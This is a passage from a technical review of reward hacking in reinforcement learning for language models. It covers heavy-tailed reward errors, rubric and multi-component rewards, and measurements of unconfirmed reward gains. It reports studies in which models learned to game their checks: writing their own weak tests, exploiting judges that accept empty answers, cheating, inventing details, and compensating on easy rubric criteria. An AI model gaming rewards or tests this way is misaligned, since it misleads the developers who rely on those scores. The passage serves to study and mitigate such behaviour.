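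*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for policies whose outputs share features. If the proxy reward is wrong only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, the errors barely affect the policy over a given training time, even with exact gradients. But the maximum initial probability allowed for these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee weakens in long runs.

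In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, an honest strategy earns 0.8 on average and an exploit earns 1. If the exploit starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest strategy first, but with exact gradients and enough further training it always ends up using the exploit.

Some training methods also limit the effect of a large reward directly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, the resulting advantage cannot exceed 7/√8, or about 2.5. If seven outputs get ordinary rewards, a reward of 1,000 for the eighth already brings its advantage close to this limit, and raising that reward to a million increases the advantage very little.

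### A jump must first be sampled

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled outputs, so it cannot directly reinforce a behaviour that never appears in them. A run with 64 prompts per step, 8 samples per prompt and 600 steps produces 307,200 outputs. If the policy's probabilities did not change, a behaviour with a one in 100,000 chance per output would appear about three times, and one with a one in a million chance would have a 26% chance of appearing at least once. The chance of sampling at least one of the Pareto rewards above 1,000 from the earlier example would be about 0.03%.

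This makes the policies in Theorem 1 with the lowest KL divergence practically unreachable, though a concentrated gain can still require little divergence. Under the same Pareto distribution, about one base-policy output in 300,000 earns more than 67. Applying the construction at that level doubles the mean with 0.11 nats instead of 0.013, which is still about a third of the 0.307 nats needed to double the mean of an exponential reward.

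A model may also fail to learn an exploit that it produces only a few times. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accepted empty responses such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". In one run with such a judge, the model produced only 5 of these responses in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit them.

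The researchers then made the patterns more common by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. They calculated each pattern's *exposure*, its expected number of rewarded appearances per step at the start of training. In all 12 main runs where the model learned an exploit, the first one it learned was the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off, and the time it took to do so was almost inversely proportional to its exposure, as in the two-behaviour model. At a constant rate, collecting 234 rewards in 307,200 outputs requires about one rewarded exploit per 1,300 outputs. This is a much stricter condition than appearing once, although these results come from one small model and a narrow set of exploits.

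### Probabilities change during training

A behaviour that is very unlikely under the base policy may still appear during training, because every update changes the policy. Suppose an exploit requires two unusual steps, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so that it starts with a probability of one in a million. If the first step earns some reward by itself and training makes it happen half the time, the exploit's probability rises to one in 2,000, or about 150 appearances in 307,200 outputs. Training does not raise the probability in this way if the steps earn nothing until all are complete.

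In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems in which a model could earn full reward by exploiting the scoring, for example by writing its own weak tests. They found that how often a policy did this at the start can be a poor guide to how soon it would do it in half of its outputs. Policies that exploited the scoring more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that level, while a policy that rarely did so could discover the exploit and quickly come to use it more. Sampling more outputs per prompt tended to make policies reach that level sooner. They also modeled how reinforcing an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on others, so a few problems where the exploit is easy to find may be enough for it to start spreading.

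Models also differ in whether they learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters did, and eventually cheated about 60% of the time. A related model with 7 billion parameters learned to cheat only after fine-tuning had introduced the behaviour, but its rate then reached 96%.

A later exploit can replace the first one to spread. In three of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern began to spread quickly 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Its starting exposure was lower, but the judge accepted it more often. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that varied training environments can also help an initially rare strategy. If reinforcement in one environment carries over to others, a strategy that works in many of them can overtake behaviours specific to each, and the rarer it is at the start,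 the more environments it needs.

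## Rewards built from many components

Developers often build a reward from several scores because no single score covers everything they want. Many now use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for a prompt. Another language model, the judge, checks an answer against the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways to turn this assessment into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the reward is the normalized sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single score. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), most rubric training uses a weighted sum.

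Rewards without rubrics are often sums too. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used a seven-part reward to train models to write code. The weights were 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for resembling a reference solution, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as adding up the components and applying GRPO to the total.

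Designers weight the components of a reward by importance, but which components supply a high total also depends on how much each one varies and on the shape of the tail of its distribution.

### Shares of a high total

Suppose the components are independent and Gaussian, and component i has weight wᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. If the total exceeds its mean by x, component i supplies on average

x · wᵢ²σᵢ² / (the sum of all the weighted variances)

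Here, a high total reward comes from many components deviating together, though the components have different distributions. Conditioning on a high total tilts the distribution of every weighted component by the same θ. If a weighted component is Gaussian, this shifts its mean by θ times its variance.

Suppose ten components have equal weights, but one has a standard deviation of 3 and the other nine have standard deviations of 1. The wide component has a variance of 9, the same as the other nine combined, so it supplies half of any excess. If the total is four standard deviations above its mean, the excess is about 17, of which the wide component supplies about 8.5 and each of the others about 0.94.

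Designers of league tables face the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the others have 1, publications account for 78% of the variance of the index. They also discuss a 1960s measure called the *effective weight*, which is the covariance of a weighted component with the total, divided by the variance of the total. They object that it can't be a portion of the variance because it can be negative. For jointly Gaussian components, however, it is exactly the expected share of an excess, and a negative value means the component tends to fall when the total is high.

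Correlated components therefore gain influence. If the dean's three indicators all have a variance of 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of those two supplies 39% of an excess and publications only 23%. (Formatting features can also interact, so that their effects on a score do not simply add up, as measurements in the next section show.)

Cator and Ferrari justify this common tilt for long sums of whole-number terms with differing log-concave distributions. They show that, given a high total, the terms' distribution lies between those produced by slightly weaker and slightly stronger tilts. The Gibbs conditioning principle can fail when the variances have a finite sum. This can happen if a designer ranks the components and gives each one half the weight of the one before. If each component has a variance of 1 before weighting, the weighted variances are 1,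 ¼, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 4/3. The first component then supplies, on average, about three quarters of any excess, however long the list. Tilting correctly predicts this average but not the first component's variance, which falls from 1 to about ¼ once the total is known.

### Easy and hard criteria

A rubric criterion is usually either met or not, so its contribution has a maximum. Tilting by θ multiplies the odds of meeting a criterion with weight 1 by exp(θ). Suppose a rubric has ten independent criteria of equal weight, and the base policy meets each of the first five half the time and each of the other five 1% of the time.

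| Tilt θ | Chance of meeting an easy criterion | Chance of meeting a hard criterion | Hard criteria's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 3% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 26% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% | 54% |

The easy criteria supply nearly all of a small gain. The hard ones matter only under strong optimization, when the easy ones can add little more. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the fixed points assigned to a criterion express how much it should count, not how strongly it distinguishes the answers a model currently produces.

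Liu and colleagues found that the easier component dominated when they rewarded models for both correct mathematics and answers under 4,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first declined. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they reduced the weight of the length reward to three quarters and to half. This changed the proportion of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a reduction to a quarter had a clear effect. The easier component can also be the more important one. In a tool-use task in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing.

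### One heavy-tailed component

Now suppose nine components are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth follows the Pareto distribution with tail 1/x³. The Pareto component has a variance of 0.75, which is 8% of the total variance. But if the total exceeds its mean by 30, equating the slopes of the negative log densities, as for quality and error, implies that the nine Gaussian components together contribute about 1.2 of the excess and the Pareto component about 28.8, or 96%. When a component has a heavy tail, its variance is therefore a poor guide to its share of a rare excess.

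When every component is heavy-tailed, which one jumps can depend on the weights. In *Large Deviations for Weighted Sums of Stretched Exponential Random Variables*, Gantert, Ramanan and Rembart (2014) consider independent terms with the same stretched-exponential tail. They prove that, to leading order in the exponent, the chance of a high total depends on the weights only through their sum, which sets the mean, and the largest weight, which sets the size of the jump. *Large deviations for infinite weighted sums of stretched exponential random variables* (2019) extends the theory to infinitely many terms.

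Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of 100 components, each with the tail exp(−√x), where one component has weight 2 and the rest have weight 1. The component with weight 2 needs a jump of only x/2 to produce an excess of x. By the single-jump estimate, it is 3.5 times as likely as the other 99 combined to produce an excess of 400, and about 50 billion times as likely to produce an excess of 10,000.

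With the power-law tail 1/x³, by contrast, doubling a component's weight makes it eight times as likely to produce a jump of a given size, however large the jump. A component of weight 2 alongside 99 components of weight 1 would cause only about 7% of the jumps.

If the tails differ, the heaviest one determines the rate, and it may belong to a component that the designer subtracts. Gantert, Ramanan and Rembart give an example in which a third of the terms have negative weights and the terms' lower tail is heavier than their upper tail. A high total then comes from a subtracted term taking an extremely low value. A penalty score that occasionally takes huge negative values could inflate a reward in the same way.

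### Raising several totals at once

Even when a designer requires several averages to rise, for example both helpfulness and accuracy over n outputs, a few outputs can supply the gains. In 2026, Gantert and colleagues proved the *few-big-jumps principle* for independent outputs that each receive k scores with stretched-exponential tails. The scores of one output may depend on each other. If the required excesses are much larger than n^(1/(2−α)), the scale of the transition described earlier, at most k outputs typically supply all k excesses.

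The limit of k comes from the concave cost. Suppose more than k outputs make large contributions. Each contribution is a list of k numbers, and more than k such lists are linearly dependent, so some contributions can grow while others shrink without changing any total. Because the cost is concave, at least one direction of this exchange never raises the cost. Following that direction eventually reduces one contribution to zero, and repeating the process leaves at most k.

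A single extreme output may be enough to raise every total. In an example based on their formula, each output has two scores, which are the fourth powers of Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5. For a million outputs, the negative log probability of one average rising by 1 is about 500 nats. For both averages to rise by 1, it is about 667 nats if a single output supplies both excesses and 1,000 if separate outputs do. Requiring the second rise therefore adds only a third to the negative log probability. If the scores are independent, the single-output and separate-output values are equal, and separate outputs are the more likely cause because there are far more pairs of outputs than single outputs.

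### Putting the components on the same scale

One remedy for unequal influence is to standardize each component, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO. For each prompt, they take a group of answers, subtract the group mean from each component, divide by that component's standard deviation, and only then add the components. Standard GRPO divides only the total, so if one of two answers scores 0, the advantages are the same whether the other satisfies one binary component or two. With GDPO, the advantages differ between these cases. In a tool-use task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

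Hu and colleagues also change the scaling, by replacing the covariances in GRPO's divisor with correlations. This raised average coding accuracy by between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points over GRPO. But it changes only the size of the update for the whole group, not the sum in the numerator. In one of their examples, a single component supplies 91% of the variance of the total, and that component still determines most of the ranking after the change.

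*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that standardizing the components is still an implicit choice of weights. Standardizing also changes the scale of a heavy-tailed component but not the shape of its distribution, so that component can still supply nearly all of a large enough excess. It also leaves the correlations between components unchanged.

*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) corrects for correlations by multiplying the weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. With equal intended weights, every component then has the same correlation with the total, so for Gaussian components, when the total is high, each is above its mean by the same number of standard deviations on average. But the new weights can be negative. If one component has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two others, which are uncorrelated with each other, its weight becomes −0.71.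 A reward with that weight would penalize improvements in something the designer values. In most of the indices they studied, Paruolo and colleagues found that no set of non-negative weights could give the indicators their stated importance.

Equalizing the components can also amplify noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between a judge's average score for answers that meet a criterion and its average score for those that do not. The gap averaged 22 but varied between criteria with a standard deviation of about 9. This variation caused ranking errors. The total ranked a pair of answers correctly 99% of the time when the variation favored the better answer, but only 86% of the time when it favored the worse one. Yet using the true labels to equalize the gaps lowered the proportion of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3%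 to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's noise on that criterion.

### Limiting what one component can add

A cap on each component works like the insurer's reinsurance. If no component can add more than c above its mean, the total can exceed its own mean by t only when at least t/c components are above theirs. Fan and colleagues set such limits from the typical low and high scores within each group of answers, and this gave the best rankings among the methods they compared.

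The drawback of capping a component is that an outstanding answer earns no more on it than a good one. Caps also limit each component separately, so a single exploit can still raise all of them at once if, for example, one phrase misleads the judge on every criterion.

A reward built from capped components can rise while answers get worse, without any single component jumping. The criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are binary, so each can add only its own weight. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers attribute this to compensation, in which a model that misses the critical decision makes up the points on easier criteria. They tested the incentive before training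 by editing answers. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% left its score on the physicians' criteria unchanged, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had proposed a smoother limit that also discourages compensation. They replace each reward r with

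log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here r_ref is the reward of a good enough reference answer. Under the standard model for training rewards on comparisons, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference. The transformed reward is nearly linear well below the reference and flattens above it, rising by at most log 2, about 0.69.

If judgments of different properties are independent for a given answer, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log probability that the answer is good in every respect. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed sum is higher for the first answer because its probability of beating the reference on both properties is 0.81, about 1.8 times the second answer's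 0.4455.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformation improved results on both properties and reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Its effect depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens before the model has improved much, and if it is too high, the transformation does almost nothing. Setting the reference to zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward.

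### Requiring every component to be good

A stricter rule gives credit only when several criteria are met together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the medical criteria this way. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, above the sum's 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit is still added across groups, so one group can compensate for another.

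This rule gives a weak signal early in training. If the criteria in a group are independent, the benefit of making one more likely is proportional to the probability that all the others hold. In a group of five equally weighted criteria, a sum gives 20% of the group's weight for each one met. Under the strict rule, meeting one criterion adds an average of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of that weight if the model meets each of the others 30% of the time, and 66% if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The rule therefore rewards progress much more when an answer is nearly complete.

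Judging errors also accumulate. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 20 criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all 20 only 36% of the time. Using the lowest component score as the reward has a similar weakness, since the noisiest component often determines the reward. *RAR^2* (2026) estimates how reliable each criterion is by separating stable differences between answers from noise in the judge's verdicts.

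Designers can also make one component conditional on another. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO improved from 53.1% to 57.7% on AIME, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of dependencies between criteria to adjust their scores before adding them. Designers can instead treat some components as constraints with a threshold. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind, by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), needed ground-truth evaluations to find the right thresholds.

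### Averaging several reward models

The components may also be several reward models meant to measure the same quality. Averaging them reduces the errors they do not share. Suppose quality and each model's error are Gaussian with variance 1, and the errors are independent of quality. Quality then accounts for half of a high score from one model. It accounts for 83% of a high average from five models if their errors are independent of each other, but only 63% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 67%.

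Heavy-tailed errors remain a problem even if they are independent. With the tail 1/x³, one of five errors must be five times as large to shift the average by the same amount, so a given large error is 25 times less likely in the average than in a single model. But the average's tail is still a power law, so errors still dominate at high enough scores. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Wang and colleagues, concluded that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

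### Qualities that no component measures

None of these rules directly protects a quality that the reward omits. If that quality and the total reward are jointly Gaussian, selecting for high reward changes the quality's average in proportion to their correlation. With a correlation of −0.3, selecting outputs four standard deviations above the average reward lowers the average quality by 1.2 standard deviations. With a correlation of zero, the average does not change.

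In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled a system with limited resources and a reward that covers only some of the attributes people value. They gave conditions under which continuing to optimize any such reward eventually makes overall value arbitrarily low, as the system takes resources from the omitted attributes to increase the rewarded ones. They also showed that people can do better if they can update the reward over time.

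In the medical rubrics, no criterion prohibited unnecessary high-risk tests, so recommending one changed the summed reward by only +0.3 points. When groups of criteria had to be met together, the change was −1.4 points, close to the size of the noise. Only the full method produced a substantial penalty, of 5.8 points, because it adds conditions that can rule out harmful behaviour the original criteria did not cover.

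## Where the reward gained in training comes from

Three measurements help show whether a gain in reward is spread across many outputs and features or concentrated in a few, and how much of the gain is real.

One measure is the share of the gain in mean reward that comes from the top 1% of outputs. Calculating it involves ranking the outputs of the base and trained policies separately by reward, then subtracting the base policy's reward from the trained policy's at each rank. The average of these differences equals the gain in mean reward, and the measure is the share of their sum that comes from the top 1% of ranks. This share is 1% if every reward rises by the same amount, 5.6% if the mean of an exponential reward doubles, and over 99% for the policy described earlier that doubles the mean of a Pareto reward by earning more than 1,000 on one output in 1,000.

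Another is the share due to the few most important features. The last is the share that also appears in the score of a stronger judge, usually a larger reward model that training does not optimise. Researchers often call this score the *gold reward* and use it as a stand-in for true quality.

Most of the experiments below report averages over outputs, so the evidence on the top 1% is indirect. It comes from the tails of the reward distributions, which indicate whether a few outputs could account for a large gain.

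### The tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were harder to classify because they had an outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

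A sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about outputs with a probability of one in a million, so the study also used a gradient-based search to find token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, but Llama would write it with a probability of about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in mean reward. If the reward is normally distributed, the best policy with that divergence gains about 5.2 standard deviations. The search therefore found no jump that yields a large gain in mean reward for a small KL divergence. But it optimized only for score, so it could have missed slightly lower-scoring texts that Llama is far more likely to write. Both reward models are also small and old by current standards.

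*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail for each prompt from rewards between 0 and 1. It fits a power law to 1/U, where U is the gap between a reward and 1. Because the rewards have a maximum, a heavy tail in 1/U means that many outputs score close to 1. It is not evidence that one output could supply an enormous reward. The estimate also depends on how many of the highest scores it uses, since too few make it noisy and too many include scores from outside the tail.

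Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, but with a power of 8, a score twice as large as another becomes 256 times as large. They then used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on these scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model.

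When the scores were raised to a power and training used a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With the original scores, the two rewards separated less clearly. Both sets of scores rank all outputs identically, so the collapse must come from the size of the extreme scores. When a penalty based on Rényi divergence replaced the KL penalty, the gold reward usually rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores, instead of raising them to a power, gave the same pattern.

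A reward model's scores can have light tails on ordinary outputs but heavy tails on the outputs that a policy learns to produce during optimisation. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Such attacks can produce meaningless text that still scores highly. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell.

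### Reward that a stronger judge does not confirm

These tail measurements concern the sum over outputs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how the gain divides between quality and error, and between features. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small reward models from the same two families, running each of the four combinations three times. Each run used 600 steps, 64 prompts per step, 8 samples per prompt and a KL penalty of β = 0.005. The gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models. Wang, Du and colleagues put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and call the difference *rent*, the economists' term for income earned without creating value. Rent corresponds to the error in earlier sections.

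By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in the judge's gold reward. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later gain in proxy reward was error.

Across the four combinations, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. This plateau resembles the ceiling on quality that an exponentially distributed error produces. It could equally mean that the KL penalty held the policy back, which is Wang, Du and colleagues' explanation, or that small models soon run out of easy improvements.

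| Policy and reward model | Proxy gain not confirmed | Error due to formatting | Error associated with length | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 41% | 35% | 22% | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, Qwen | 61% | 8% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, Llama | 43% | at most 4% | 30% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, Llama | 66% | at most 4% | 22% | 30% | 98% |

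To find which features contributed to the error, Wang, Du and colleagues wrote eight automatic rules that each delete one feature, such as formatting or disclaimers, and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. The fall in error after a deletion measures that feature's contribution. All eight rules together explained 6% to 30% of the error gained in training. Formatting alone explained 35% in one combination, more than all eight together, partly because deleting some other features increased the error. For example, closing summaries usually raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward, so deleting them usually increased the error.

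The deletions barely changed the length of the answers, so the researchers estimated length's contribution by comparing answers of different lengths that separate runs gave to the same prompt. This estimate is only a correlation, and it overlaps with the contribution of formatting. Together, length and the eight features accounted for at most half of the error.

Some of the remainder probably comes from the content of the answers. When asked about 300 nonexistent laws, towns, novels and other things, policies trained against the Qwen reward model almost always invented details. Policies trained against the Llama reward model invented details much less often, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Before this training, the Qwen and Llama policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so training against the Qwen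 reward model strengthened an already common tendency. They had left only 10% and 21% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, so the avoidance was mostly new.

In each case, the change in behaviour matched the reward model's scores. The Qwen reward model scored answers with invented details higher than answers that admitted uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on the two starting policies' answers. Neither reward model gave much higher or lower scores to answers that repeated a user's wrong suggestion, even though the gold reward for such answers was much lower, and training did not make them more common.

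These changes are broad across outputs because they affect most answers to the relevant kind of question. The error was moderately concentrated across features, and no measured feature accounted for more than about a third of it. Few training prompts were about nonexistent things, so the probes do not measure what fraction of the training gain came from inventing details.

### How far to trust the judge

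The confirmed share is only as reliable as the gold reward. One of the two models that supplied the gold reward is the Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked with meaningless text. The proxies were also trained on preferences labelled by the gold reward, so they may share some of its errors, and a gain from a shared error would count as confirmed quality.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. The models failed to score the sound answer higher in 16% to 32% of pairs, with rates of 17% and 32% for two small models from the Skywork series. The larger versions that served as the gold reward may do better, but these results make it unsafe to treat the confirmed share as exact.

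Liu, Bo and colleagues also edited each reward model to make it insensitive to the internal directions associated with its three or four worst kinds of flaw. For those kinds of flaw, the edited models preferred the sound answer more often, by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Each reward model's errors therefore had several sources, but a few directions accounted for a substantial part of them.

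Some independent evidence supports the gains in the rent-seeking experiments. Judges from an unrelated model family preferred the trained Qwen policy's answers to those from before training in 66.6% of comparisons. The unconfirmed share of the gain was also smaller with a better proxy. When Wang, Du and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers without further training, that share fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

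They then added random audits to training, which replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and penalized answers with unusually large errors. They kept the product of the audit probability and the penalty size constant. Auditing 2% of samples with large penalties gave a win rate of 67.2%, barely above the rate without audits, while auditing 20% with penalties a tenth as large gave 71.4%. A penalty can itself make the training signal heavy-tailed, since the rare, large penalties produced advantages as low as −28.7, compared with −7.5 for the frequent, small ones, and a few samples therefore dominated each update.

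The policies in these experiments had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers also checked some larger public models. In three model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became more common during preference training, then stayed flat during a later stage that rewarded only checkable answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a much narrower feature that spread in OpenAI's models. A reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them often.

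### Predicting which features will grow

If the gain comes from particular features, changing how the reward model scores those features should change what the policy learns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this with the same Qwen policy. They retrained the reward model to raise or lower its scores for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. The control was a copy retrained in the same way but without these changes. They then trained each of six partly trained policies for 200 more steps with each of the eight altered reward models and with the control, for a total of 54 runs.

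Before the runs, they sampled answers from each policy and scored them with the old and new reward models. By the Price equation mentioned earlier, a small training step changes the average level of a feature by roughly

κ · (covariance of the feature with the change in reward)

where κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. This forecast requires no list of the features that the reward model values. As an alternative, they gave each feature a price, equal to the average fall in score when they deleted it, and treated the change in reward as a sum of price changes.

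With two of the altered reward models, many answers hit the length limit, and the researchers excluded those runs under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, the covariance explained 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length, while the rewards for each feature taken separately explained 50%. Nearly all of the difference came from length, where the covariance explained 84% of the change and the separate rewards only 7%. A reward model that scores headers more highly also gives higher scores to the long answers that contain them, and the separate rewards don't account for this.

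The forecast also worked for three genuine upgrades of the reward model, explaining 66% of the changes with coefficients fixed beforehand. Formatting and length increased under all three, while gold reward rose and error fell in both the early and final measurements. More formatting therefore does not by itself show that training is exploiting the reward.

Error over a long run is harder to predict. The covariance ranked the six altered reward models by their effect on error after 20 to 30 steps with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the ranking had largely reversed (−0.77). A short trial run would have misled developers in the same way. The three genuine upgrades kept their order.

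### Formatting features do not add up

The same experiments show a problem with assigning each feature a share of the reward. On 18,537 answers, deleting headers and bold text lowered the proxy reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. Either kind of formatting is enough to get most of the reward, so deleting only one kind has little effect.

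Each feature's share then depends on which is deleted first. List markers account for 6% of the joint effect if they are deleted first and 64% if they are deleted second, which leaves 94% or 36% for headers and bold text. Averaging over the two orders gives 35% for list markers and 65% for headers and bold text, but this is a convention for dividing the credit and does not measure two separate effects. The exact division described earlier applies only when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. For these reward models, it is safer to treat all formatting as one feature.

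### Training stops short of the KL optimum

If training reached the KL-penalised optimum, which is the base policy tilted towards higher reward with strength 1/β, the long-run response to a small change in the reward would be proportional to 1/β, so halving β would double it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in 18 further 400-step runs, half of which used a reward model that gave higher scores to formatting.

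| β | Long-run rise in formatting elements per answer | Rise expected at the optimum, scaled from the first row | Time constant, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 17 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 15.6 | 42 |

Reducing β to a quarter of its value raised the response by a factor of 1.9 instead of 4. The initial rate of change hardly depended on β. The results fit a model in which training itself adds a penalty of about 0.0065 to β. In a later test, the added penalty was 0.0029 after the score for formatting was raised and zero after it was cut, so the model describes only some runs.

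As explained earlier, stopping training short of the optimum favors features that are already common. Answers at the start of these runs contained about 32 formatting elements on average, so training could reinforce formatting immediately.

### Features inside a model trained on mathematics

The features discussed so far are properties of the text. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for features in the model's internal activity. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and rewarded it only when its answer was correct and in a required format. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activity at one layer into thousands of patterns, of which only a few are active at once. They applied the same autoencoder to the original model and all later checkpoints, so each pattern kept its meaning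 throughout training.

Only about ten of the 12,288 patterns changed substantially. Those that strengthened responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the marks around formulas. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened patterns to the activity of the original model, without any training. This technique is known as steering.

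| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched the trained model within the margin of error, which is up to about 9 percentage points for these figures. Du and colleagues say that steering recovered around 80% of the gain from training. Adding random patterns did not have this effect.

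The score is roughly accuracy in any format multiplied by the rate of using the required format. By this estimate, format accounts for 87% to 98% of the gain, depending on which factor is changed first. The gain was therefore spread across many outputs, but most of it came from a single feature, as the model learned to put answers it could already work out into the required format. This was hardly an exploit, since the answers were correct.

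Longer training also improved reasoning. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the model used the required format 98% of the time. Du and colleagues identified a set of patterns that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them reduced its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but strengthening them in the original model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had gained in that test. The reasoning gain was therefore harder to reproduce with a few fixed patterns than the formatting gain.

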